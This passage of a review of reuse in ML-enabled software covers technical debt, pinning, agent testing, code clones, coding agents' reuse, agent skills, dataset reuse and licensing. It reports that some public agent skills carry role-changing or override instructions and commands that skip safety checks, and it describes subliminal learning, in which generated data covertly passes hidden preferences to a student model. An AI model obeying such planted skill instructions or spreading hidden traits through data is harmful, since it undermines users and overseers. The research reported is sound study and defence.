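Software developers use the term technical debt for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor in 1992, comparing the extra work to interest on a loan. For example, loading a model without specifying its version saves a few minutes, but if the publisher changes the model, developers may spend days trying to work out why the program's answers are different.

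Yasmin and colleagues list several kinds of debt that reused models could create, including undocumented changes to a model's structure and unclear rules for passing data between models. They call the list "conjectured". They observed the practices in code but didn't measure how much time or money the projects later spent as a result.

Recupito, Pecorelli and colleagues, in *Technical Debt in AI-Enabled Systems*, asked 53 AI practitioners how often they met nine forms of debt and how serious they considered them. Each person read short descriptions of six situations. Five of the nine forms are particularly relevant to reuse:

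| Form of debt | Meaning | Met at least sometimes | Very or extremely problematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glue code | A large amount of code only moves data into and out of general-purpose packages | 20 of 37 (54%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |
| Pipeline jungle | Data preparation has grown step by step until it is hard to manage | 18 of 36 (50%) | 19 of 36 (53%) |
| Scattered library use | Calls to machine-learning libraries are spread over many files | 14 of 36 (39%) | 27 of 36 (75%) |
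| Correction cascade | One model learns to correct another, and further models may build on the result | 12 of 36 (33%) | 9 of 36 (25%) |
| Undeclared consumers | Other systems use a model's output without its developers' knowledge | 8 of 37 (22%) | 30 of 37 (81%) |

Glue code was the most common of the nine forms but one of the least serious. Undeclared consumers were the rarest but caused the most concern, partly because uncontrolled access to a model can help an attacker. Changes to the model can also mislead these consumers. For example, the finance department might use the email sorter's records to count refund requests. If the developer replaces the model and the new one puts some of those emails under "complaints", the department could see refund requests fall by 10% even though customers are asking for as many refunds as before. Undeclared consumers may be more common than the survey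 found, because developers can't report consumers they don't know about.

A correction cascade could develop in the same system. If the sorter often confuses refunds with exchanges, a developer might train a small second model to correct that mistake. A later version of the sorter may no longer confuse the two, but the second model will still change the sorter's answers and may make correct ones wrong. The developer has to retrain or remove the second model whenever the sorter changes.

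The survey is limited as evidence about reuse. The researchers asked about AI-enabled systems in general, so some respondents may have been thinking of models they had trained themselves. They recruited participants through Prolific, a paid research platform, and 24 of the 53 worked in companies with fewer than ten employees. Many respondents rated situations they had never encountered, so their ratings may reflect how alarming the description sounded. For example, 14 of the 37 who rated undeclared consumers had never encountered them. The answers date from August 2022, before ChatGPT made hosted language models common in ordinary software.

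Technical debt can be worth taking on. In the cost model described earlier, a shortcut reduces the work of adapting a component, *A*, but increases its monthly upkeep, *m*. If it saves two days at the start and adds half a day of work each month, it saves time overall only if the system lasts less than four months. That may suit a prototype, but the team should fix the shortcut if the prototype becomes a product.

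### Pinned versions, model lists and regression tests

Pinning a model means having the program load an exact revision of it. A label such as "main" is less reliable because it points to whichever version is newest. Pinning prevents unnoticed changes to the model's files but not to the libraries that run them, so a team should pin the library versions too.

A pinned model also misses improvements and security fixes, so the team needs to check for new versions periodically and test them before switching. A hosted model can be pinned only if the supplier offers fixed versions, and only until the supplier withdraws the version in use.

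Banyongrakkul and colleagues recommend that developers keep a list of the models in use, recording each model's role and how the team has tested it. The entry for the image generator's text encoder could give the encoder's exact revision and licence, state that the generator depends on it, and name the tests to repeat after a change. The list is more likely to stay accurate if the program reads the model names from it at start-up, because a separate document soon goes out of date when developers forget to edit it.

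Regression tests repeat the same checks after a change to show whether anything has become worse. For the email sorter, a developer can keep several hundred labelled emails and run them through each new version. If the model always gives the same answer to the same email, any difference in the results comes from the change.

Agents are harder to test because they can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. One of the people Lyu and colleagues interviewed had run the same agent twice with the same model and received different scores. Suppose a team has *n* = 100 test tasks and the agent has a probability *p* = 0.7 of completing each one. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of

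√(2*np*(1 − *p*)) = √(2 × 100 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 6.5 tasks.

Two runs of an unchanged agent will differ by eight tasks or more about a quarter of the time. If the score falls from 70 to 62 after the supplier updates the model, the team can't tell whether the update caused the fall. Repeating every task ten times with each version would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to about two percentage points, and a fall of eight points would then be convincing evidence that the update made the agent worse.

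That would require 1,000 runs for each version, and the same interviewee said that testing an agent after every code change would be too expensive. Teams reduced the cost by using smaller models, testing representative samples of tasks and running the tests in stages. For example, a team could run a few cheap checks after every change and do the repeated runs only for a new model version.

The evidence that these remedies work is mostly opinion. Lyu and colleagues surveyed people who build agents, and 78.2% considered it effective to combine several levels of evaluation and update them continually, while 75.3% considered measures that reduce the cost of evaluation effective. These figures don't measure how many failures the methods prevented. Recupito and colleagues found that practitioners mostly looked for technical debt by hand, with little support from tools.

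The repository studies didn't compare failures between projects that used these remedies and projects that didn't. Researchers could start with the sample from Yasmin and colleagues, in which 47 projects specified, or pinned, a model version and 354 did not. But teams that pin versions may also test more carefully, so a simple comparison could overstate the benefit of pinning. Following projects before and after they begin pinning would be more informative.

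The case for pinning is still strong, because it takes a few minutes and directly prevents one cause of unexpected changes. Lists and regression tests need continuing work, and their value depends on how many models a system has and how much harm a wrong answer would do. For a single downloaded model that sorts internal emails, a pinned version and a few hundred test emails may be enough. A company whose agent edits customers' code has much more reason to test repeatedly before it accepts a new model.

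## Reusing code by library, by copying and through AI coding agents

Developers of systems built around trained models still maintain mostly ordinary code, including the code that prepares data and runs the models. They can install such code as a library, copy it from another project, or have an AI coding agent write it. All three methods can produce a working program at first, but their differences appear later, when someone fixes a fault in the original code.

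Suppose a function that crops photographs before they are passed to a model has a bug that cuts off too much of one edge. If the function is in a library, its maintainers fix it once, and each project gets the fix when it updates. A team that has pinned an old version has to choose to update, but it can tell from its dependency list that the bug affects its project. If a team copied the function, the bug stays in the copy until someone on the team hears about it and recognises the code, which may have been renamed by then. If an AI coding agent wrote the function, it may have repeated a mistake common in the programs it was trained on. No record links the function to those programs, so nobody can warn the team.

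A project that copies or generates code instead of depending on a library also avoids library updates, which can introduce a fault or remove a function.

Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes a security flaw that spread through copied code. Meta's Llama Stack, a framework for running language models, accepted data over a network without checking who had sent it. It unpacked the data with pickle, a Python format that can run code as it loads, so an attacker could have run programs on the machine. Meta quickly switched to a safer format. Oligo Security then found the same pattern in other frameworks, including Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, vLLM and SGLang. These needed their own fixes, because Meta's fix protected only people who updated Llama Stack.

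### Copied code in 2,928 systems

Researchers call a copied piece of code a clone and distinguish four types. A Type 1 clone differs from the original only in spacing and comments. A Type 2 clone may also have different names, and a Type 3 clone has added, removed or changed lines. A Type 4 clone does the same job with different text, so a search for matching text can't find it.

Sens and colleagues looked for clones in the 2,928 open-source Python systems described earlier. When they selected these systems, they removed copies of whole projects by keeping only the oldest of any group with identical README files. Otherwise, every duplicate project would have counted as copied code.

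The researchers used the plagiarism detector JPlag to compare the code that defines models in each pair of systems. A match required at least 100 consecutive identical tokens (names, symbols and keywords). They found matches in 1,690 systems (58%), with an average of 18 partly matching files each. By comparison, 1,209 systems (41%) loaded pre-trained models from a hub.

Sens and colleagues also report that 65% of the systems reuse machine-learning assets, and that 75% of the systems with pre-trained models also contain clones. These percentages don't quite match the counts. If 75% of the 1,209 systems with pre-trained models contain clones, about 907 systems do both, and 1,209 + 1,690 − 907 = 1,992 systems do at least one, which is 68% of the total. The researchers don't explain the difference, but by either figure about two thirds of the systems reuse models or the code that defines them.

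If the 75% figure is right, clones are much less common in systems without pre-trained models, at 783 of 1,719 (46%). Downloading models evidently doesn't replace copying code. This may be because projects that use neural networks heavily have more occasion to do both.

The 58% is an uncertain measure of copying. A match doesn't show who copied whom, so the 1,690 systems probably include some whose code others copied. The researchers traced only the most widely copied code to its source by hand. They also compared the systems only with each other, which misses code copied from smaller projects. Many of the systems are research prototypes, and a fault in copied code does little harm if nobody still uses the prototype. In a sample of 160 systems, only 20% were applications for end users.

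Much of the copied code comes from a few sources. Sens and colleagues found that 301 projects had copied model code from Microsoft's unilm repository and 193 from Hugging Face's Transformers library. A fault in a popular part of unilm could therefore require separate corrections in hundreds of projects.

Developers also copy code within a project. In *Clones in Deep Learning Code*, Jebnoun, Rahman and colleagues (2021) compared 59 deep-learning systems written in Python with 59 traditional ones and found that clones made up a larger share of the code in the deep-learning systems. They found no significant difference in smaller samples of Java and C# systems. In six projects they examined closely, cloned code was more prone to bugs than other code. Code for constructing models accounted for 36% of the clones but half of the clones that had needed a bug fix. The researchers identified fixes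 by words such as "bug" and "solve" in developers' notes, so these counts are approximate.

### Why developers copy model code

Jebnoun and colleagues suggest that developers copy code because they try many slightly different versions of a model. Sens and colleagues suspect that developers copy a model's code to modify it, since many of the matches were incomplete. But a match could also be incomplete because the original changed after someone copied it.

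Neither team asked developers for their reasons. Sens and three colleagues have since begun a survey of practitioners that includes questions on reuse. In June 2026 the project's web page, Ruhr University Bochum's *Study of ML-Enabled Software Systems*, still invited people to take part, and no results seem to have appeared by early December.

Hugging Face's Transformers library keeps all the code needed to run a model in one file, even if that means repeating code from other models. *Maintain the unmaintainable* (Hugging Face, 2025) reports that one short function, `rotate_half`, appears in more than 70 files. An earlier Hugging Face essay, *Don't Repeat Yourself*, gives four reasons for this design. Volunteers can correct one model without breaking others. Users often read and modify the code, which is easier when it is all in one place. Research moves so fast that a shared "standard" component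 may soon be out of date. Published models rarely change, so there is less need to make the same change in every copy.

The last reason partly answers the usual objection to copying, but the copies still need bug fixes. Hugging Face therefore marked copied code with a comment naming its source, and used a tool to keep each copy identical to the original apart from the model's name. When someone corrected the original, the tool could correct the copies too.

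The code kept growing, so Hugging Face changed the method. A contributor now writes a short file that states which parts a new model takes from existing ones and what is different. A program expands this into the full file that users read. Hugging Face reports that the code people maintain by hand now grows by about 25 lines a day, down from 362. The single-file policy was still in place in April 2026, when Hugging Face's *mlinter* (2026) described a remaining drawback: each new model may depart from conventions that the rest of the library relies on.

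A copy can thus receive corrections if a tool has a record of where it came from. Hugging Face's system works only inside its own library, so it doesn't help the 193 outside projects that copied code from the library. Their developers could at least record the code's source, revision and licence in a comment, so that someone could later check whether the original has changed.

### Generated code and the case for provenance

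Mikkonen and Taivalsaari (2025) argue in *Software Reuse in the Generative AI Era* that generated code is a new form of reuse, in which developers rely on code they may not understand. An AI model learns to program from existing code, so its users indirectly reuse fragments of that code. The generated code may combine ideas from many unnamed projects without reflecting any human developer's understanding of the design. Developers have to judge its quality themselves, and wrong code can look convincing. Mikkonen and Taivalsaari accept that skilled developers may be able to do this for small amounts of code, but doubt that anyone can for whole systems.

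They compare the practice to "cargo cult programming", in which people include code without understanding why it is there. They acknowledge that this began long before AI coding tools. Developers were already building systems from packages they hardly knew, often choosing them by popularity. But a newly generated function, unlike a popular package, has no record of working for many other people.

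Whether this counts as reuse depends on the definition. Mikkonen and Taivalsaari's definition includes the use of existing "software knowledge", which would also cover a programmer who writes a function from memory. Under either definition, the practical problem is that the team has no original to consult.

Tests and review may make up for generated code's lack of a track record. A library's success elsewhere is only indirect evidence that it will work in a new system. If a generated function gives the right results on a team's own data and an experienced colleague has read it, the team may have better evidence than a download count.

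This is a good reply for behaviour that the team can specify and test, but a weaker one for faults nobody thought to look for. Llama Stack's use of pickle, for example, could have passed every test of whether messages arrived correctly. Tests also can't show whether generated code resembles copyrighted work too closely, though Mikkonen and Taivalsaari mention commercial tools that search for such similarities.

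The reply also depends on teams writing tests. Sens and colleagues found unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, in only 954 of the systems they studied (33%). In the median system with tests, the tests directly covered 6% of the functions. The true figures are probably higher, because the researchers searched only for Python's built-in testing framework and many projects use pytest instead.

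Reviewers may also overlook generated code that repeats what a project already has. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 617 pull requests (proposed code changes) to crewAI, a popular open-source project. For each one, they used a model to score how similar each new function was to each existing function, and recorded the highest score. The average was 0.29 for agents' changes and 0.15 for people's. Some of this difference could come from the size of the changes, since adding more functions gives more chances of a high score.

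In a wider sample of 3,858 pull requests, reviewers' comments on agents' changes contained less anger and disgust than their comments on people's changes. Huang and colleagues infer that reviewers tend to overlook duplicated code. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the duplication itself, because they measured only the emotional tone of the comments, and a reviewer can politely ask an agent to remove a duplicate.

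Some developers are more careful with AI-written code than with their own. One person interviewed for *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) triple-checked such code and still felt uneasy about it. Of the 62 developers surveyed for the paper, all of whom had used AI tools, 23 reported using more code from outside sources (including AI suggestions) than before, 12 reported using less and 27 reported no change.

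Activity logs from 800 developers show a small difference in the same direction. Between October 2022 and October 2024, the number of times developers pasted outside material into their code editor rose by about one a month among users of an AI assistant and by 0.4 among non-users. The pasted material could include error messages as well as code. The logs are also weak evidence about today's coding agents, which edit files directly, so developers don't need to paste their code.

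### Do coding agents build on existing code?

An agent that works on a project repeatedly can reuse the project's functions or write new versions of them. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in September 2026 with five established Python libraries. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote 75 series of five programming tasks. Each task required three new functions and had about 11 hidden tests.

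The OpenAI model also wrote a reference solution for each task, which had to call functions already in the library and, from the second task on, functions from earlier tasks. The agents received a description of what the new code should do, but not the names of the library functions that could help. They started each task in a new session, but their earlier code stayed in the project. The instructions listed the functions they had already written and encouraged reusing them.

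The researchers measured reuse by comparing each agent's code with the reference solution. If the reference solution called four existing functions and the agent called two of them, the reuse rate was 50%. They tested four AI models, each with two harnesses (the software through which a model reads files and runs commands). This gave eight configurations and 3,000 attempted tasks.

| Model and harness | Library functions reused | Own earlier functions reused | Series with duplicated logic | Tests passed |
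|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, OpenCode | 75.7% | 86.4% | 17.1% | 91.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, mini-SWE-agent | 68.8% | 84.2% | 21.1% | 90.8% |
| GLM-5.3, OpenCode | 56.1% | 73.7% | 33.6% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenCode | 61.6% | 67.0% | 36.8% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3.7-plus, mini-SWE-agent | 48.9% | 67.7% | 37.1% | 71.1% |
| GLM-5.3, mini-SWE-agent | 55.3% | 71.7% | 39.7% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, mini-SWE-agent | 62.8% | 71.1% | 42.7% | 81.2% |
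| Qwen3.7-plus, OpenCode | 50.5% | 67.8% | 46.7% | 71.9% |

The range from 17.1% to 46.7% is a share of task series, not of code. A series counts from the first task in which an agent duplicates a function's logic onward, and the table averages the share over the five tasks. The researchers counted a function as duplicated if the agent didn't call it but did call at least 80% of the functions it relies on. They applied this test only to functions that rely on at least three others, so copies of simpler functions didn't count.

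By the fifth task, an average of 50.8% of the series contained duplicated logic, up from 13.8% after the first. Ma and colleagues present this as a problem that grows as a project continues. However, the measure can only rise, because a series that has counted once continues to count. If each task independently had the same 13.8% chance of introducing a duplicate, the share after five tasks would be

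1 − (1 − 0.138)⁵ ≈ 52%.

The rise is therefore about what a constant rate of duplication would produce. The duplicates still accumulate, but the figures don't show that agents create them more often in later tasks.

The evidence is better that agents reused their own functions less often over time. The average rate fell from 83.9% in the second task to 69.1% in the fifth, although the instructions still listed the functions. The agents had nearly always opened the relevant code, so they hadn't simply failed to find it. Between the first and fifth tasks, the share of library functions they read fell from 83.6% to 35.4%, but the share they reused fell only from about 65% to 61%. The researchers suggest that agents learned from their own earlier code how to call these functions.

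The researchers also varied what they told one configuration, Qwen3.7-plus with OpenCode, about its earlier work. With no information, it reused 30.0% of its own functions. It reused 67.8% when given a list of the functions and what they did, but only 29.2% when given the full source code. The list, unlike the source code, came with encouragement to reuse the functions, which may explain part of the difference. With the list, the agent also reused fewer of the relevant library functions, 50.5% compared with 58.9% when it had no information and explored more widely.

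In these three conditions, the share of series with duplicated logic ranged from 46.7% to 70.7%, while the share of tests passed stayed between 70% and 72%. Tests can therefore show that generated code works without revealing that it repeats existing code. A team that wants to avoid duplicates has to check for them separately, and can also give the agent a short list of existing functions and tell it to use them.

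The experiment doesn't show how agents compare with people, because no human developers did the tasks. A low reuse rate isn't always a fault, since an agent may find a good solution that differs from the reference. The results come from only five Python libraries.

### Reusable instructions for agents

Developers can also package instructions for agents as agent skills and share them. A skill is a folder containing a text file called `SKILL.md`, sometimes with scripts and reference documents. It might tell an agent how to review a database change. When the agent starts, it reads a short description of each installed skill, and it loads the full instructions only when a task seems to need them.

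*What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 138,133 public skill files from 20,556 repositories. The researchers' software ran 31 checks based on the official specification and published advice about security and good practice. It found at least one defect in 91.8% of the files and an average of 2.5 defects per file. The table shows some of the defects.

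| Defect | Share of skills | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Description doesn't properly say when to use the skill | 52.3% | The agent may not select it |
| Name repeated as a heading | 44.3% | Wastes a few words |
| Too much code or too many examples in the main file | 37.0% | Takes up space the agent needs for the task |
| Installation notes, change logs, licence text or unfinished sections | 16.8% | Distracts from the instructions |
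| Instructions over 500 lines | 10.4% | Takes up space the agent needs for the task |
| Attempts to change the agent's role or override other instructions | 6.8% | May conflict with what the user wants |
| Model names, file paths or commands specific to one system | 5.8% | May fail on other systems |
| Passwords, private file paths or commands that skip safety checks | 5.8% | May expose data or cause damage |

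Zhang and colleagues warn against concluding that 92% of skills are broken. A repeated heading and a published password both count as defects. The number of checks also matters, because a file with an 8% chance of failing each of 31 independent checks would fail at least one about 92% of the time.

The most common serious problem is a poor description. In 67.0% of skills, the description was missing, too long, too vague or otherwise flawed in a way that could keep an agent from choosing the skill. The researchers tested the effect on 20,000 skills with a search program that matches words, using queries based on each skill's own metadata. The program ranked the right skill first in 88.5% of cases when the description had no such defect and in 82.6% when it did. Most skills with poor descriptions were still easy to find, at least with queries that resembled them. Real agents use a language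 model to choose, which could make the gap smaller or larger.

Skills marked as AI-generated averaged 3.23 defects, compared with 2.34 for the others, and 18.9% had a safety defect, compared with 8.2% of the others. This doesn't show that AI writes worse skills than people do, because many AI-written skills carry no mark and careless authors may be more likely to leave one in.

People who copy a skill can miss later corrections, as can people who copy code. *Inside the Skill Market* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,497 software engineering skills from four marketplaces. Only one marketplace, ClawHub, gave version information, and most of its skills had never changed after their first release. Someone who has copied a skill therefore has no standard way to learn of a correction. Cao and colleagues also found that about half of the skills had no examples, whereas Zhang and colleagues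 found too many examples in 32.1% of theirs. A skill's author can avoid both problems by putting one or two examples in the main file and the rest in a separate document.

Zhang and colleagues tested automatic repair by giving 200 defective skills to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a list of each skill's defects and the relevant guidelines. The model corrected 58.4% of the defects and introduced about one new defect for every 17 skills. It corrected none of the commands that skipped safety checks and none of the text resembling an attempt to hijack the agent, though the sample contained few of either. The researchers therefore recommend a separate safety check after any repair, which skill authors can't bypass.

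## Reusing training data collected for another purpose

A developer can read a borrowed function or agent skill before relying on it, but a dataset of a million labelled photographs is too large to check in full. A developer who reuses such a dataset has to trust its makers' decisions about which cases to include, what to label and which rules the labellers should follow, even though the makers took those decisions for their own purpose. The dataset may also have a licence, and the people who appear in it may have agreed to one use but not to others.

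Suppose a university has published 10,000 emails that customers sent to an online shop. Students sorted them by topic for research on text classification. A company now wants to use them to train a model that picks out urgent emails.

| What comes with the dataset | Why it suits sorting by topic | How it can fail for urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of cases | The university took equal numbers of emails on each topic | Few emails are urgent, because customers in a hurry telephoned |
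| Labels | Each email has a topic | No email has a label for urgency |
| Labelling rules | An email on two topics gets the label of the first | A refund request that ends by reporting a burning smell counts only as a refund request |
| Licence | It allows research | It forbids commercial use |
| Consent | Customers agreed to a study of email topics | They didn't agree to a company's product learning from their complaints |

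The company could pay people to label the same emails again. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024), a guide to developing datasets, gives the example of the First Impressions dataset. Its second version kept the original audio and video but added transcriptions and an "interview" label, for research on models that explain their decisions. New labels don't change who appears in the data or what those people agreed to, and the guide advises checking that the licence allows the new purpose. It also warns that some datasets stay public although nobody should use them in practice. The Boston house prices dataset, for example, remains online so that researchers can repeat old results and study its social bias.

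### Borrowing between tasks

Reusing labelled data saves the time needed to label new data. Labelling 10,000 emails at 20 seconds each takes about 56 hours, and having a second person label each one doubles that. Teams that test their models on the same shared data, such as a set of photographs, can also compare scores directly. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, add that well-resourced institutions bear the cost of a shared dataset, which makes it easier for others to take part in research.

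Koch and colleagues measured how often researchers use datasets created for a different task. They used Papers With Code, an online catalogue of machine-learning papers, to compare each dataset's original task with the tasks of the papers that later used it. Their sample covered 133 tasks, such as image generation and sentiment analysis. In the median task, 57.8% of dataset uses involved a dataset from another task. The median was 71.9% in computer vision and 27.4% in language processing.

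Researchers borrow datasets from other tasks even when purpose-made ones exist. In the median task, 62.5% of the distinct datasets in use were created for that task, but researchers used them less than the borrowed ones. Koch and colleagues point to incentives, because a good score on a well-known dataset helps a paper gain acceptance. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation tested their models on datasets designed for that purpose. Many used ImageNet, whose makers collected photographs for recognising and locating objects.

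The researchers also measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when papers use all datasets equally and 1 when they all use the same one. The median task's coefficient had reached 0.60 by 2020. If five datasets shared 100 uses, a split of 58, 20, 10, 7 and 5 would give about that value. Datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

When many people rely on the same dataset, a fault in it affects them all. Publishers later withdrew two of eight widely used face recognition datasets, MegaFace and MS-Celeb-1M.

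Koch and colleagues stress that borrowing isn't a fault in itself. Their figures cover research papers up to 2021, not commercial products, and don't separate datasets with new labels from those reused unchanged. Newer counts suggest that heavy reuse continues in at least some fields. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) examined 172 open datasets about students and teaching and found that 116 (67%) came from an earlier publication. In neuromorphic engineering, which develops brain-inspired sensors and chips, *LAND* (2026) found that researchers cite about 14 datasets for each new one released. These counts don't measure how well the data suited their new purpose.

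### Faults that surface late

In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021), researchers at Google interviewed 53 people in India, the United States and four African countries. The interviewees built AI systems for high-stakes purposes such as diagnosing cancer and detecting landslides. The researchers use "data cascade" to mean a series of harmful effects that begins with a problem in the data. They found that 92% of interviewees had experienced at least one cascade and 45.3% at least two.

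The 92% figure does not measure how often reused data fails, since 74% of the interviewees had collected data from scratch, often because their field had no suitable dataset. It also includes cascades of any severity, which could range from wasted time to harm to patients. The category closest to reuse, poor documentation passed between organisations, affected 20.8% of interviewees (11 people).

A developer in clean energy reported training a model on satellite images of the north-eastern United States, but couldn't apply it to the target region because the terrain, clouds and pollution were different there. The developer also had to guess at missing details about when a power plant's readings were taken, and the readings turned out not to match the satellite images.

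Another interviewee used insurers' past decisions on claims as labels and estimated that 10 to 15% of them were wrong. The insurers made those decisions to settle claims, not to train a model. If the test data come from the same records, measuring accuracy won't reveal the errors, because a model that repeats them will score well. Sambasivan and colleagues report that some cascades took two to three years to appear.

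### Wrong labels in shared test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated how many labels are wrong in ten popular test sets. A program used a trained model's predictions to flag items with doubtful-looking labels. Five paid online workers then reviewed each flagged item, or a sample of the flagged items in the two largest sets. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

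On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The share ranged from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% in QuickDraw, a set of quick sketches. It was 5.8% in ImageNet, but the true figure may be nearer 20%, because experts rejected the labels on 16% of the 1,000 images they examined that the program hadn't flagged.

More than half of those rejected labels were incomplete rather than false, because the image showed two things from ImageNet's list of categories and the label named only one. This would matter to someone who reuses the images to test whether a model can list everything in view, though it may not matter to a developer who wants a model to name one object per picture.

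Wrong labels can also hide which of two models is better. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 items in a test set have wrong labels. A model that correctly answers one of those 30 gets no point for it, while a model that repeats the wrong label does.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches on the 970 correctly labelled items | 880 | 885 |
| Matches with the 30 wrong labels | 20 | 5 |
| **Score with the original labels** | **900** | **890** |
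| True answers on those 30 items | 5 | 20 |
| **Score with corrected labels** | **885** | **905** |

Model A leads by 10 points with the original labels, but Model B leads by 20 with the corrected labels. This could happen if the people who wrote the original labels also labelled A's training data, and A learned their habits. Correcting one label can change the lead by at most two points, so only a lead of more than 60 is certain to remain after 30 corrections. A lead of 10 could disappear after five corrections and reverse after six.

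The example is deliberately unfavourable to A. If both models repeat the wrong labels equally often and give the true answers equally often, correcting the labels does not change the lead. Northcutt and colleagues found that the ranking of 34 ImageNet models stayed largely the same after they corrected or removed the wrong labels.

When the models were tested only on images with corrected labels, NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. NASNet's fall may be exaggerated, because the program proposed corrections using predictions from ResNet-50, a network related to ResNet-18. This selected images that ResNet networks were likely to get right.

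Even with perfect labels, a lead of 10 can be due to chance, as in the earlier comparison of two email sorters. To reduce the uncertainty from wrong labels, a developer needs to recheck only the items on which the models give different answers, because models that give the same answer get the same score whatever the label is.

### Licences and consent

A dataset may have accurate labels but still not be licensed for the new purpose. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of 1,858 text datasets used for fine-tuning. Legal and machine-learning experts gathered each dataset's licence information and looked for a licence that the dataset's authors had given to the data rather than to the accompanying code. Hugging Face listed no licence for 69% of the datasets. After the experts' search, 31% still had none.

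The listed licences were often wrong too. Hugging Face labelled 462 datasets as allowing commercial use, but the experts agreed on only 176 (38%). They found that another 122 (26%) were for non-commercial or academic use only, and they found no licence for the other 164. Mahari and colleagues suggest that contributors often mistook a licence for code on GitHub for a licence for the data.

These percentages depend heavily on a few sources, because five of the 44 collections in the audit contained 1,711 of the 1,858 datasets. A mistake that one collection repeated for hundreds of datasets would greatly affect the totals.

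*Don't Trust the Label*, a later audit by Jewitt and colleagues, traced licences from datasets through models to applications. In 87,639 of these chains, the dataset, model and application all had a licence. Where the dataset had share-alike terms, which require anyone who adapts the work to keep the same licence, those terms reached the application in only 4.7% of cases, compared with 95.1% for permissive licences. Many developers would have chosen a permissive licence for their own software anyway, so the second figure doesn't show that they take care to preserve the dataset's licence.

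*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and broader audit, found that 35.5% of steps from a model to an application replaced restrictive licence terms with permissive ones. The team also built prototype software that could resolve 86.4% of licence conflicts in applications.

Permissively labelled datasets, like the models described earlier, seldom include the required licence text and copyright notice, so developers who reuse the data often can't pass these on. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt and colleagues found both in only 2.3% of these datasets. Of the models trained on datasets that did include both, 27.6% kept the notice.

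Books3 shows how much a dataset's origin can matter. It contained 196,640 books from a pirate library but circulated under the permissive MIT licence. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, which was approved in July 2026.

Consent is harder to check than a licence, because the people in the data usually had no part in writing it. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of research on datasets, discusses medical data from the Pima, a Native American people. Machine-learning researchers have used these data thousands of times to practise predicting diabetes. The survey also describes a dataset that its publisher withdrew in June 2019 after a *Financial Times* article. Copies remained available, and research papers continued to use them. A developer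 who finds such a copy may never learn that the publisher withdrew the original.

### Data that another model generated

A developer who lacks suitable training examples can ask a language model to write or label some. This is quick, but the supplier's terms may restrict how the developer can use the results. OpenAI's terms, which forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, made up 12.3% of the licences in the audit by Mahari and colleagues. The researchers note that people dispute whether these terms bind someone who reuses the data but did not generate it.

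Generated labels also include the model's mistakes. If a model files every exchange request under "refunds", an email sorter trained on its labels will learn to do the same. A test set labelled by the same model would count those errors as correct, so people should label the test emails.

Another risk is that generated data can pass on traits that nobody can see in the data. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeats the experiment with models anyone can download.

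The researchers first instructed a model to love a particular animal. This "teacher" then continued lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that wasn't a properly formatted list and kept 10,000. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on these lists and asked it to name its favourite animal. For comparison, they trained a second student on lists from a copy that had received no instruction about animals.

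With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, students became more likely to name several of the animals their teachers favoured, including the panda, the eagle and the phoenix, but less likely to name the elephant, the dog or the tiger when their teachers favoured those. The effect was larger for politicians. A student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named Trump in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for the comparison student. Google's Gemma showed a weaker effect than Qwen, and Mistral's Ministral showed almost none.

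Looking at the numbers would not have revealed the preference. A simple classifier for telling the teacher's lists from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5.

The preference may transfer because the teacher and student share a base model. An instruction to love owls slightly changes the probabilities of everything the teacher writes, including numbers. Because the student started with the same weights, training it to produce similar numbers also tends to move its other answers towards the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that started from different random weights.

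Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this condition with small language models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They counted how often a student model preferred the animal more strongly than every comparison student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every comparison | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
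| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The transfer therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but it is far stronger with one. The gains in the last three rows are small, and those rows exclude the many runs that didn't beat every comparison.

Part of the signal is how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn with the same frequencies. This preserved 40 to 92% of the transfer in three versions of the Pythia model. A preference for certain numbers can be too slight to notice in one list but still add up over 10,000 lists.

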